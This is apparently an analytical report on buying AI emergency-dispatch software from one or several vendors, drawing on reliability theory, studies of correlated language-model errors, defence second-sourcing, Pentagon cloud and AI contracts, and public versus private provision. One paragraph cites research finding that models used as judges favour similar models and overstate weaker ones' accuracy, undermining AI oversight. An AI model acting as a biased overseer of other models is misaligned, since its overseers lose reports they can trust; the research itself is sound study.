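The FAA had backup lines on November 13, but the flood of messages reached those too. The network stabilized once L3Harris blocked El Dorado and a second site, in Texas. An authority with two vendors should therefore be able to quickly cut the link between them, limit how many messages can cross it, and forbid both vendors from making changes on the same day.

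### Wrong answers

Software can also keep running and give a wrong answer. A standby vendor doesn't help then, because nobody knows to switch. The second vendor can catch mistakes only if both products process every call and the authority compares their answers, which adds $4m a year in computing costs in the illustrative region.

Suppose each product gets the address wrong on one call in a thousand, or 2,000 calls a year. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on one call in a million, or two calls a year. The two products would disagree on nearly all of the first product's 2,000 errors, and the call taker could then ask the caller to repeat the address. The cost is about $2,000 for each error caught. There would be about as many false alarms, when only the second product was wrong. The caught errors and false alarms together would mean about 11 queries a day across twenty centres,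 which is manageable.

Independence is even less likely for wrong answers than for outages. Eckhardt and Lee explained why in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors* (1985). They imagined many teams writing programs to the same specification without any contact. Let θ(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on input x. Some inputs are harder than others, so θ varies. The chance that two programs both fail on a random input is

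E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

where E[θ] is the average failure rate. Independence would give only the first term. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. Two teams that never speak to each other will therefore still tend to fail together.

When the same calls are hard for both products, joint failures can be much more common, even if neither vendor has copied anything from the other. Suppose that nine-tenths of calls are clear and both products always get them right. The other tenth have bad lines, unfamiliar accents or duplicated street names, and each product gets 1% of those wrong. Each product still makes one error in a thousand calls. If their errors on the hard calls are independent, both are wrong on one hard call in 10,000, which is one in 100,000 of all calls, or 20 a year. That is ten times the number expected if errors were independent across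 all calls.

Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that independently written programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities independently wrote 27 versions of a program for a simplified missile-defence problem. Each version had to pass 200 test cases to be accepted, and was then run on a million more. Six never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of cases. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 cases. Their individual failure rates implied only about 130 such cases if failures were independent. Eight failed at once on a few cases. Some programmers had made the same mistake, such as comparing the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which goes wrong when a computer rounds the numbers. Others had made different mistakes that caused failures on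 the same unusual inputs.

The experiment used students and one small problem, so an authority cannot assume its factor of ten applies elsewhere. The finding that independently written programs can fail together has held up, and the theory gives a good reason to expect it.

Littlewood and Miller extended the theory in 1989 and showed that if two teams work by different methods, joint failures can be rarer than if the failures were independent, because the inputs that are hard for one team may be easy for the other. For an emergency service, this suggests comparing different kinds of data. A crackling line will cause errors in a second speech model as well as the first, but it won't affect the location data from the caller's phone. Checking the transcribed address against that location might catch more errors than a second transcript, and would probably cost less.

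### Shared errors between language models

Language models have more in common than Knight and Leveson's students did. Developers train them on much of the same text, and some build on each other's models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. It used two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and 14,042 questions and the other with 349 models and 12,032 questions.

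On the smaller leaderboard, each question had three wrong options, so two models that both answered wrongly would agree a third of the time if they chose at random. They actually agreed 60% of the time. On the larger leaderboard, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13% expected by chance. Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed more. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies, and on the smaller leaderboard accuracy mattered more than having the same developer. An authority that shortlists the two best products may therefore choose a pair that makes unusually similar mistakes.

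A Google model and a model from the company Writer stood out because they gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed. Those questions were about 22% of the total. A customer who bought both models for variety would have got almost none. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two.

The 60% figure is how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. It doesn't measure how often both are wrong, so it is not a β. An authority that compares two products' answers needs both numbers. If both products get the address wrong on 20 calls a year and choose the same wrong address on 60% of them, the comparison misses 12 errors. There are far more than three possible wrong addresses, which should lower the rate of agreement, but two streets with similar names could easily mislead both products in the same way.

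*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. It compared 130 models using a measure of similarity that corrects for accuracy and accounts for the probability each model gives to each answer. Models acting as judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, and Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself. Rather than asking a third model which of two vendors is right, an authority should therefore check their answers against addresses that its own staff have confirmed.

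*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.591 between the errors of different small models estimating unknown quantities. Averaging n answers with a pairwise correlation of ρ is equivalent to averaging n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent answers. Answers from 30 different models are therefore equivalent to only 1.65 independent answers. Answers from two are equivalent to about 1.26, so the second model contributes about a quarter of what an independent one would. Repeated answers from the same model had a correlation of about 0.91, which makes two of them equivalent to 1.05 independent answers.

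Voting can even lower accuracy. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested models on legal questions and found that those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, but voting couldn't identify which one. A weak second product can therefore make the results worse if the authority lets it outvote a strong one. Asking the caller again when the two products disagree avoids this problem, because the products don't have to settle the question themselves.

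Some evidence favours mixing models. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports an experiment in which AI agents wrote programs, and a majority vote among three versions cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. It also describes a study in which combining different models made programs more reliable, but by less than half as much as would be expected if the models failed independently, and the gain depended heavily on the choice of models. Choosing a good combination in advance is difficult. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) selected the 200 most diverse sets of models by one measure and compared them with sets of similar ability. The diverse sets gave the same wrong answer slightly less often, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

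None of these studies used emergency calls. Exam questions with tempting wrong options may exaggerate how often models make the same errors. But background noise on a phone line reaches every product in the same recording, so shared errors could be more common in dispatch than on the exams. The results still make independence a bad default assumption, so an authority without its own measurements should expect a second language model to miss a good part of the first one's errors.

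### Why separate buyers end up with one model

Twenty centres that each choose their own software may still end up with little variety. *Algorithmic monoculture and social welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows how this can happen, using a model in which two firms hire from the same group of applicants. Each firm can rank the applicants with its own staff or with an algorithm that both firms share. The algorithm is more accurate than either firm's staff, so each firm does better by adopting it, whatever the other does. But when both adopt it, the second firm to choose uses the same ranking as the first, with the same mistakes. The two firms together can then end up with worse employees than if neither had used the algorithm, even if nothing breaks down.

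The result doesn't apply directly to emergency centres, because they don't compete for callers, but they face the same incentive. Each centre has good reason to buy the most accurate product and no reason to buy a slightly worse one so that the region keeps a working alternative. Variety benefits only the regional authority, which is also the only body that can decide to pay for it.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market with real résumés, in which each of 20 firms interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms had chosen independently, about 0.3% of applicants would have got no interviews. When each firm picked a language model at random to rank applicants, around 20% got none, because the models kept rejecting the same people. In emergency dispatch, the people repeatedly failed might be callers with a speech impairment or an uncommon dialect. Transferring such a caller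 from a full centre to a neighbouring one doesn't help if the neighbour's software fails on the same voice.

### Measuring β before signing

Vendors have no reason to know how often they fail at the same time as a rival, so the authority has to estimate this itself. The easiest way to start is with the layer-by-layer count in the table above. Each bidder lists the cloud regions, base models, network lines and login services it depends on, with the hours each was down in recent years. The authority adds up the hours down for the dependencies the two bidders share and divides by one bidder's total downtime.

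Published values are a weak substitute. IEC 61508, an international standard for industrial safety systems, uses a checklist to assign equipment such as sensors and valves a β between 0.5% and 10%, depending on how well the designers have separated the two units. Judging by the 32% in the table, two AI products on the same cloud could be far above that range.

The authority can also compare the dates of past outages at the vendors' other customers. Suppose one vendor had 40 outages in two years and the other kept running through all of them. By a common statistical rule, β, counted in outages instead of hours, is then probably below 7.5% (three divided by 40). This can be falsely reassuring, because the worst shared failures are rare and long. A nine-hour collapse like AT&T's every five years would add 1.8 hours a year to the region's joint downtime, but two years of records would probably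 not include one.

Drills can reveal a different kind of problem, a backup that exists but does not take over, as happened in 2014 and in Dallas. An authority that switches off the main system on an ordinary weekday, with call takers ready to work by hand, learns whether the second vendor can carry the full load and how long the changeover takes. In some drills, the main system should keep running but stop delivering calls, because Intrado's software missed that kind of failure.

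To estimate how often both products give wrong answers, the authority can run them on its own recorded calls. The dispatch log often shows where the crew eventually found the patient, which gives the correct address at little cost. In the example, both products are wrong on one call in 100,000, so a test of 10,000 ordinary calls would most likely contain no joint errors. It is better to test a large number of hard calls. A year's worth of them, about 200,000, would cost $400,000 per product at $2 each, and should produce about 20 joint errors if the difficulty of the calls is the only thing making the products fail together. If there are 100, something else is also contributing. If the products give the same wrong address almost every time both are wrong, like the models from Google and Writer, the authority should count them as one vendor for this purpose, whatever their contracts say about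 who built them.

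## Buying from several vendors, and what defence procurement shows

An authority that wants more than one vendor can split the work between two, pay a second to stand by, let several bid for each new job, or divide the system into parts and buy each separately. Under each arrangement, the authority pays twice for something different.

Splitting the calls by district is the cheapest of these in the illustrative region, adding $2m a year to the $10m that one vendor would cost. The authority also has to build and test a link that passes incidents across district boundaries. But neither vendor can take over the other's centres at short notice.

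A standby vendor set up in all twenty centres costs $6m a year and can take over during an outage. The authority has to retest the standby whenever the dispatch system or the maps change, or it may not work when it is needed.

To hold a competition for each job, the authority approves several vendors in advance, and they bid for orders such as equipping three more centres. If four vendors each maintained regional certification and support at $2m a year, the region would pay $6m a year for three sets it doesn't need. Vendors won't cover that cost themselves unless they expect to win enough orders to recover it.

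Dividing the system into modules avoids most of this duplication but needs more testing. If the authority approves two products for each of four functions (transcription, translation, triage and summaries), there are 16 possible combinations. Running 10,000 recorded calls through one combination costs $20,000 at $2 a call, so a full round of tests costs $320,000, or almost $4m a year if the vendors update their products monthly. Testing only the combination in use is far cheaper but leaves the authority without a tested replacement.

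Integration can be a large contract in its own right. In July 2026, Accenture Federal Services won an order worth up to $821 million over five years for "core integration support" on the Pentagon's War Data Platform, which standardizes data for AI applications (Edwards, 2026, *Accenture Federal Services Wins CDAO Task Order for WDP*). The order also covers work such as moving older applications, so its value doesn't show the cost of integration alone.

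Defence buyers have the longest record of second-sourcing, which means keeping a second vendor producing, or ready to produce, for the same requirement. Letts, McGinn and Beutel (2023), in *Back to the Future*, found that the cost of qualifying and testing a new source often deters buyers, even when adding one might save money later. They advise buyers to secure data rights early and to move away from leader-follower arrangements, in which the original maker teaches a rival to build its product.

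### How a rival affects price and investment

Anton and Yao (1987), in *Second Sourcing and the Experience Curve*, modelled a government that signs an initial production contract with the developer of a weapon, then holds an auction in which a second firm bids against the developer for the remaining units. The developer's costs fall with experience, and only the developer knows them. Anton and Yao worked out which initial contracts cost the government least while giving the developer a reason to reveal its costs. Under these contracts, if the developer's costs turn out to be high, the government stops buying the new weapon and switches to an even more expensive alternative. Without that threat, a developer with low costs could claim to have high ones.

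An authority can therefore use an alternative it would rather not buy, such as an older product, to put pressure on a vendor's price, as long as the vendor believes the authority would switch. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research body that advises the Pentagon, describes something similar in ordinary budgeting. If one weapon becomes too expensive, a military service may buy more of a substitute without holding a formal competition between the two.

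Riordan and Sappington (1989), in *Second Sourcing*, were more pessimistic. In their model of defence procurement, a second source often adds little value, and in many cases it leads to a worse expected outcome than a single source. The usual explanation is that a developer invests in a design because it expects to profit from production, so it invests less if a rival will get part of that production.

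Suppose a dispatch vendor could spend $1.5m on an improvement that would save it 20 cents a call. Over five years, a vendor that handled all of the region's 2 million calls a year would save $2m, so it would make the investment. A vendor that handled half the calls would save only $1m, so it wouldn't.

This argument is stronger for fighter engines than for dispatch software. The Pentagon may be the only important buyer of an engine, but a dispatch vendor that serves ten such regions would save $20m from the improvement, or $19m if one of them split its calls between vendors. The split would barely reduce the vendor's incentive to invest in its general product. It could reduce investment in purely local work, such as correcting one region's street data, but the authority can pay for that directly.

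*Dual Sourcing in Repeated Procurement Competitions* uses a two-period model with learning and entry costs, and finds that splitting production lowers the buyer's expected cost in some cases.

### What a split costs in lost learning

In the manufacture of aircraft and missiles, unit cost tends to fall by a fixed percentage each time cumulative output doubles. If that percentage is 15%, the nth unit costs

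c(n) = c(1) × n^(−0.234)

because 2^(−0.234) is 0.85. Suppose the government needs 1,000 engines. A single maker gets all the experience of building 1,000, while two makers with equal shares stop at 500 each, one doubling behind. Their engines are therefore 17.6% dearer (1 / 0.85 = 1.176). Competition has to cut prices by more than 15% before the government saves anything, and it also has to cover the cost of setting up the second maker.

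An uneven split raises total cost less than an even one. If one maker gets a share s of the output, the total cost is s^0.766 + (1 − s)^0.766 times that of a single maker. For a 70/30 split the multiple is 1.159, so prices need to fall by only 13.7% to offset the increase. But the smaller maker's engines then cost about 33% more than a single maker's would, while the larger maker's cost 9% more, so the smaller maker may not put much competitive pressure on the larger one.

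### The fighter-engine competition of the 1980s

In the 1970s Pratt & Whitney was the only maker of the F100 engine, which powered the Air Force's F-15 and F-16 fighters. *The Next Great Engine War Was Not What You Thought It Was*, a history in *Defense Acquisition Research Journal #109*, reports that the Air Force had to renegotiate its contract after the Navy dropped out of the programme, which added $522 million to the cost. The F100 also wore out quickly and sometimes stalled so badly that the pilot had to shut it down and restart it in flight. The Air Force spent $115.5 million to develop a rival engine at General Electric (GE), partly to have a proven alternative.

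For fiscal year 1985 the US Air Force split its fighter engine order, buying F-16 engines from GE and F-15 engines from Pratt & Whitney. The split cost more than giving the whole order to either company, according to *Review of the Alternate Fighter Engine Competition* (1984) by GAO, which audits federal spending for Congress. GAO still judged the decision reasonable. GE had offered better warranty terms under a split, and the Air Force expected future savings, more responsive vendors and protection from disruptions in production.

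Pratt & Whitney and GE then competed every year. For fiscal 1990, Pratt & Whitney won orders for 138 engines and GE won orders for 93, according to the Los Angeles Times' *GE Beaten for Biggest Share of Jet Engine Business*.

Estimates of the savings vary. *Defense Acquisitions*, Sullivan's 2007 testimony for GAO, cites Air Force data for the first four years of the competition, which show savings of nearly 30% on buying the engines, about 16% on operating and supporting them, and 21% overall, compared with the programme's baseline estimate. Woolsey, Balaban and colleagues (2012), in *Analysis of the JSF Engine Competition*, instead compared prices with those a sole maker would have charged over time. They found lower gross savings, 11% to 18% of purchase costs, both in this competition and in a smaller one for the Navy's F404 engine. Their method is better, because a sole maker's prices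 would also have fallen with experience. These gross savings do not subtract the cost of lost learning, so the competitions achieved roughly what the example above requires and may have done little better than break even on the purchase price.

Nash, in *Competition Saves Money and Increases Capability*, rated the first competing engines twice as reliable and maintainable as the F100 they replaced, with 5% to 15% more thrust. Camm and Glennan (1993), in *The Development of the F100-PW-220 and F110-GE-100 Engines*, attribute the programmes' success partly to low technical risk, because both companies made small changes to existing engines instead of designing new ones. A dispatch vendor that adapts a proven base model is in a similar position.

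### The cancelled second engine for the F-35

The F-35 fighter was meant to use either of two engines, Pratt & Whitney's F135 or the F136 from GE and Rolls-Royce. The Pentagon stopped requesting money for the F136 in its 2007 budget, but Congress kept funding it and ordered independent studies, which reached opposite conclusions.

| | Sullivan, for GAO | Woolsey and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Extra cost of a second engine | $3.6 billion to $4.5 billion (2002 dollars) | $8.8 billion (2006 dollars) |
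| Part of this for operation and support | None | $4.6 billion |
| Saving needed to break even | 10.3% to 12.3%, across purchase and support | 40% of purchase costs, or 18% if support is competed too |

Most of the difference in cost comes from support. GAO assumed that a fleet with two kinds of engine would cost no more to maintain than a fleet with one. Woolsey and colleagues estimated that repairs and consumables would cost about 8% more, but that engineering and management would rise from $0.9 billion to $1.7 billion, and software support from $0.4 billion to $0.9 billion. Engineering, management and software support costs depend on the number of designs, not the number of engines, so a second design roughly doubles them.

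GAO's estimate of lost learning is consistent with the example above. GAO expected an equal split to add $3.0 billion, or 17%, to production costs of $17.6 billion, and a 70/30 split to add 12%. In a 2010 update, it raised its estimate of the total extra cost to between $4.5 billion and $5.7 billion, but the saving needed to break even stayed about the same, at 10.1% to 12.6%. The Pentagon's analysts sided with Woolsey and colleagues, so Air & Space Forces Magazine's *It's Still a Question of Short-term Economics* counted one vote for the second engine and two against.

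The Pentagon chose a single engine because of its short-term budget. GAO's *Joint Strike Fighter* (2011) recounts that the Pentagon's detailed analysis in 2007 slightly favoured one engine, while a partial update in 2009 slightly favoured two. In 2010 the Pentagon estimated that getting the F136 ready to compete would cost another $2.9 billion by 2016, which it considered unaffordable. When it ended the contract in April 2011, it had not done a full comparison of costs and benefits for more than four years.

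A second dispatch vendor would face the same danger. The council would have to pay for certification and installation before seeing any savings, so if it needs cuts in a bad year, it may cancel the contract after paying for most of the set-up. A multi-year budget commitment would reduce that risk.

Neither study estimated the monetary value of having a second engine as insurance against a fault in the first. The F-35 was to dominate the American fighter fleet, so a fault in a single shared engine design could ground a large part of it. Sullivan reported that an Air Force engine manager who had helped lead two earlier studies thought the benefits of a second engine outweighed its costs.

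### Missiles, and losers who don't mind losing

The record for missiles and other munitions is mixed. Boger, Greer and Liao (1989), in *Competition in Defense Acquisition*, compared what the government paid in seven programmes after bringing in a second maker with what it would have paid a sole maker. They then compared the results with how busy the aerospace industry was at the time.

| Programme | Saving or loss | Industry capacity in use |
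|---|---|---|
| TOW missile | 26.0% saved | 63.5% |
| Rockeye bomb | 25.5% saved | 70.9% |
| Bullpup missile | 18.7% saved | 76.2% |
| Shillelagh missile | 4.7% lost | 87.0% |
| Sparrow missile | 25.0% lost | 81.6% |
| MK-46 torpedo | 30.9% lost | 91.6% |
| Sidewinder missile | 71.3% lost | 82.3% |

The government saved money in the three programmes where the industry had the most idle capacity and lost money in the other four. Seven cases don't prove much, but the pattern is plausible because vendors bid before they know their costs. In a hypothetical example from Boger and colleagues, a firm that badly needs work bids $107,800, based on a cost it has an even chance of meeting. A busy firm wants a 75% chance of meeting its cost, so it bids $121,000 for the same job. An AI vendor with more customers than its engineers can handle will probably also bid high, however many rivals it has.

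Guaranteeing the loser a share creates another problem. To keep both makers in business, the government usually gives the higher bidder a minimum quantity, so neither has much reason to bid low for that quantity. Boger and colleagues call the result a "happy loser" and show one anonymous company's real bids. Its price for 20% of the order was far above what its costs would justify. Its unit price also rose for 70% and 80% of the order, where it apparently expected little competition, and its bids were higher in the second year than in the first.

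As a remedy, Alcalde and Dahm propose an auction in which the two best bidders' shares depend on their bids and the discarded bids help set the maximum price. This can cost less than a standard single-winner auction if the discarded bidders are competitive enough, but an authority needs at least three serious bidders to use it.

Other missile studies seem to disagree because they measured different things. *The effects of competition on defense contractor pricing behavior* (1988) found that a second source led the first to cut its prices more on five subsystems of a later Sidewinder. *A savings study on dual sourcing in the Defense Department* (1990) found that dual sourcing lost money on all four missile programmes it examined. Both findings can be true, since the savings from lower prices can be smaller than the cost of having a second supplier.

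A simple comparison may also mislead, because the Pentagon did not choose at random which missiles got a second maker. Lyon (2006), in *Does Dual Sourcing Lower Procurement Costs?*, found that the Pentagon added a second maker more often after the first had quality problems, and where the two would have trouble colluding without an open agreement. After correcting for this, Lyon found that dual sourcing reduced costs significantly. This is better evidence than the individual cases, though it covers only tactical missiles.

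*Competition and Technological Complexity in Procurement* cites theoretical work suggesting that splitting a contract between two bidders gives both strong incentives to collude unless they are unsure of each other's costs, as they may be early in the production of a sophisticated technology. AI dispatch vendors may have these incentives too, because two vendors that rent the same base model at a published price know a good deal about each other's costs.

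### From one cloud vendor to four

In the late 2010s the Pentagon planned to give a single company its JEDI cloud contract, worth up to $10 billion over ten years. In June 2019, *Massive Pentagon cloud contract could be awarded soon* (Eversden, 2019) reported a warning from the Pentagon's chief information officer, Dana Deasy, that further delays would harm forces in the field. Microsoft won the contract that October. Amazon sued, alleging that President Trump had interfered, and a judge stopped the work in February 2020. The Pentagon cancelled JEDI in July 2021.

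In December 2022, three and a half years after Deasy's warning, the Pentagon replaced JEDI with the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC), under which Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle share up to $9 billion of work (Copp and O'Brien, 2022, *Pentagon cloud contract to be shared by Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle*). A company that loses a ten-year exclusive contract has a strong reason to sue, so an authority should expect similar delays with a franchise.

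Vendors on JWCC, the Pentagon's cloud contract, compete for individual task orders. The Pentagon guaranteed each of them only $100,000, according to Fierce Network's *Pentagon's JWCC task orders top half a billion dollars*, so a vendor has to win orders to earn more than that. The first orders were equal, at up to $3.8 million per vendor, according to Defense Daily's *DISA Awards Initial Task Orders Under $9 Billion Enterprise Cloud Program*.

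The shares did not stay equal. An undated count by a commercial contract tracker, Sweetspot's *JWCC*, shows $743.9 million committed so far.

| Vendor | Money committed | Share | Task orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $390.2 million | 52% | 77 |
| Microsoft | $237.0 million | 32% | 79 |
| Oracle | $95.2 million | 13% | 20 |
| Google | $21.6 million | 3% | 14 |

The full value of the orders is much larger. A Pentagon official put it at $2.7 billion in 2025, according to MeriTalk (2025).

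Some of these orders attracted only one bid. Amazon was the sole bidder for a $398 million order from the Missile Defense Agency, according to OrangeSlices AI's *AWS awarded $398M Missile Defense Agency (MDA) Cloud Environment Off-Premise Segment 2* (2026). HigherGov (2026) lists an order to Microsoft for up to $48.3 million that also drew a single bid, although all the vendors were allowed to compete.

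Lock-in probably explains part of this. An agency whose software already runs on Amazon's cloud would have to move it before using Google's. The JWCC contract text released by the Department of Defense (2023) excludes migration services, so the agency has to arrange and pay for them separately. A single agency may therefore have only one cloud vendor in practice, even though the Pentagon has four.

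The Navy tried to get volume discounts while still buying from several vendors. In 2026 it combined all of its cloud use into one order for each of the four vendors, expecting steeper discounts, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Navy’s Neptune Awards Four JWCC Cloud Task Orders*. Such discounts also give a buyer a reason to concentrate its work on one vendor.

In September 2026 the Pentagon invited bids for a larger successor, worth up to $21.6 billion over ten years. *DISA Seeks Offers for $21.6B JWCC UCM Core Cloud IDIQ* (Edwards 2026) reports that vendors will have to let customers move data and applications out in standardized formats. *Pentagon to solicit entrants for next giant cloud-service contract vehicle* (Wakeman 2026) reports that the Pentagon also wants to add vendors beyond the current four. The portability rules seem likely to do more for competition than a fifth vendor would, because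 an agency that can't afford to move gains nothing from more vendors.

### Four AI developers under contract

The Pentagon also chose several vendors for advanced AI. In mid-2025 it gave OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each to develop prototypes for national security work. How much it then spent with each company does not seem to be public, but their positions soon became unequal. Anthropic's models were the first on the military's classified networks, according to *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026).

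When the Pentagon decided in early 2026 to remove Anthropic's Claude models, it had three other developers under contract but no ready replacement. Toh and Mullins wrote in October that the Pentagon was using OpenAI's models more broadly but still struggling to remove Claude from critical systems.

The Pentagon has also looked for more vendors. Stone (2026), in *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals*, reported that generals were calling start-ups, including one with 19 employees. Second Front, which helps technology companies meet the requirements for secure military networks, saw a "massive increase in demand". Much of the work was evidently in getting a model approved and connected, which a contract with a $200 million ceiling does not do by itself. In the illustrative region, it would similarly be a mistake to sign a second vendor without spending the $6m on certification,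 integration and training.

### Do learning curves apply to AI software?

The 15% figure describes people who repeatedly build the same object. Copying software takes no practice, so the hardware curve mostly doesn't apply to the product itself. Giving a software team a bigger share of the work may not make it more efficient either. Acquisition Talk's *Providing two or more sources of production doesn’t always lead to higher* (2019) points out that the connections between people multiply as a team grows. Doubling a team from ten engineers to twenty raises the number of pairs from 45 to 190.

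A developer learns from running a base model for customers all over the world. Whether one region gives its 2 million calls to one dispatch vendor or two does not noticeably change what the developer learns.

Vendors still learn from local work, so a team that has connected nineteen centres will find the twentieth easier. The region pays $4m a year for work at the centres. If that cost followed a 15% learning curve, splitting the work equally between two vendors would add 17.6%, or about $0.7m a year. Vendors also learn from mistakes on local calls, but the authority can share the corrections with both.

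The main cost of a second vendor is therefore duplicated fixed work, as it was in supporting the F-35's engines. Covering that cost can still require savings as large as those needed for hardware.

| Arrangement in the region | Yearly cost | Price cut needed to match one vendor |
|---|---|---|
| One vendor | $10m | – |
| Two vendors, ten centres each | $12m | 17% |
| The same, with lost learning at the centres | $12.7m | 21% |
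| A second vendor ready in every centre | $16m | 38% |

If competition led dispatch vendors to cut prices by 11% to 18%, as it did the engine makers, splitting the contract by district might just pay for itself. Keeping a second vendor ready in every centre would not, so the authority has to justify it by the outages it prevents.

Competition between dispatch vendors may also achieve less than it did for engines, because part of the bill goes to the AI developer. If $1 of every $5 call is model rent, $2m of the $12m for two vendors goes to the developer. The vendors would then have to cut the remaining $10m by 20% to match the cost of one vendor. The authority can reduce the rent only by requiring products that work with several developers' models, so that the developers compete too.

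## Running the service publicly

A contract covers only what the authority thought of when it signed. The vendor decides everything else, such as how many difficult calls to test before an update or how many engineers to keep on the night shift. If the authority owns and operates the service, its own managers make those decisions. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, built an economic model of the choice between contracting and public operation and applied it mainly to prisons.

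### Who decides what the contract leaves out

In the model, a manager runs a service for the government and can put effort into two things. Effort e goes into finding cheaper ways to work, which saves c(e) but lowers quality by b(e). Effort i goes into improvements worth v(i) after their cost. Both sides can see the results, but neither could prove them in court, so no contract can reward or forbid them. Ideally the manager would choose e and i to make

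c(e) − b(e) + v(i) − e − i

as large as possible.

A private manager controls the facility and can cut costs without the government's approval. Because the contract fixes the price, the manager keeps the whole saving and loses nothing when quality falls. Improvements pay less well, because the government won't pay extra for one until the two sides agree on a new price. Hart and colleagues assume that the manager and the government split the gain, v(i), equally.

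A public manager needs the government's permission for either kind of change. The two sides bargain over the net gain, c(e) − b(e) + v(i), so the manager takes the harm to quality, b(e), into account. But the government could replace the manager and still use some of the manager's ideas. If λ is the share of the net gain that would be lost without the manager, the manager gets only λ/2 of the net gain.

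| Who decides | Share of savings counted | Share of harm to quality counted | Share of improvements counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ideal manager | All | All | All |
| A private vendor | All | None | Half |
| A public manager | λ/2 | λ/2 | λ/2 |

If λ is 0.5, a public manager receives a quarter of any net gain. The private vendor cuts costs too much and puts too little effort into improvements. The public manager puts too little effort into both, and less into improvements than the vendor does unless nobody could replace that manager (λ = 1).

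Private provision therefore always costs less in this model, but its quality may be higher or lower. It is better when cost cutting does little harm, as in refuse collection. Public provision is clearly better when the harm is nearly as large as the saving, and either improvements matter little or public staff work on them almost as hard as a vendor would.

The argument that public managers have weak incentives depends on the assumption that they are easier to replace. *Soft Budget Constraints and the Property Rights Theory of Ownership* reaches a similar result without that assumption. In its model, public managers have less reason to economize because they lack control over the service and the government is more willing to cover their overspending. An in-house AI team would be in that position if its council always covered its shortfall.

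A detention centre in Elizabeth, New Jersey, shows how a vendor can cut quality in ways its contract fails to prevent. The contract specified the types of worker that the operator, ESMOR, had to hire, but it still let ESMOR hire guards whose experience was in guarding warehouse goods. ESMOR also broke the contract's training rules, and the government did little about it. When a riot broke out in June 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone.

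### Errors too rare to write into a contract

Suppose the contract in the illustrative region allows one wrong address in 1,000 calls, or 2,000 a year. The vendor finds it can save $1m a year by testing fewer difficult calls before each update. This adds 20 wrong addresses a year, all for callers who are whispering or struggling to breathe, and raises the error rate from 0.1% to 0.101%. A test of 100,000 calls would find about 101 errors instead of 100, and chance alone often moves that count by ten, so the authority could not prove a breach.

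If one in 200 of those extra errors causes a death, the region has one more death every ten years. At the $10m per death used earlier, the harm is $1m a year, which cancels the saving. If one in 50 does, the harm is $4m a year. Hart and colleagues assume that the harm from a cost cut never exceeds the saving. That assumption can fail for an AI system that handles emergencies, and the case for public provision is then stronger than in their model.

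Competition for customers doesn't protect quality in emergency dispatch as it normally would, because people don't choose which centre answers their call. Few ever learn if software sent the ambulance to the wrong street.

The condition about improvements is harder to meet. Hart and colleagues favour private companies for making weapons because innovation matters a lot and the government can test whether a weapon performs. Base models are similar in both respects. Testing and updating a dispatch system is more like running a prison, because the savings are easy to hide and innovation matters less. The theory therefore supports public control over which updates go live, but gives little reason for a government to train its own base model.

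An authority can get part of this benefit without running the whole service. If its own staff choose the test calls, run the tests and approve each update, the vendor can't save money by testing less. It could still spend less on engineers or monitoring.

The argument is strongest for the armed forces. Hart and colleagues point out that a company in control of weapons could demand a huge payment in an emergency. A government can dismiss a general it suspects of treason at once, but it would have to wait for a company to break its contract before acting, and that might be too late. A vendor of military decision-support software could similarly demand a huge payment for an urgent update.

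### Public and private utilities compared

Studies of utilities don't show that private provision always costs less. Bel, Fageda and Warner (2010), in *Is Private Production of Public Services Cheaper than Public Production?*, pooled the statistical studies of water supply and refuse collection and found no systematic saving from private production. Estache and Rossi (2002) estimated the costs of 50 water companies in Asia and the Pacific, adjusting for differences in their circumstances, and found no significant difference in efficiency between public and private ones. One likely reason is that water companies, public or private, rarely face competitors, and a sole dispatch vendor wouldn't face any either.

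The type of work seems to matter more. Kwoka (2005), in *The Comparative Advantage of Public Ownership*, compared American electricity companies and found that private ones generated power more cheaply, while public ones distributed it more cheaply. A contract can specify generation in kilowatt-hours, but distribution involves repairs and customer service, which are harder to specify. The theory suggests roughly the same division for AI.

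Differences in price and reliability between public and private electricity companies in the United States don't show what would happen if a given company changed owners. Public companies generally charge less, but they pay no federal income tax and can borrow more cheaply through tax-exempt bonds. Their customers also tend to have shorter power cuts, but many of these companies serve compact towns, where there is less line to maintain for each customer.

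Argentina provides better evidence, because about 30% of its municipalities privatized their water supply in the 1990s, at different times. *Water for Life* (Galiani, Gertler and Schargrodsky, 2005) compared changes in child mortality in these municipalities with changes elsewhere. Mortality fell 8% more where water was privatized, and 26% more in the poorest areas. Deaths from infectious diseases fell, while deaths from causes unrelated to water did not, which makes coincidence unlikely. The private companies had invested in a neglected network. Public ownership offers little protection if the government won't pay for upkeep.

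Prisons are a weak counterexample. According to Hart and colleagues, private prisons in the United States cost perhaps 10% less per prisoner, mainly because they paid guards less. Tennessee compared one private prison with two public ones over 15 months and counted 214 injuries in the private prison, against 21 and 51 in the public ones. The state still rated all three highly and warned that the prisons might record injuries differently.

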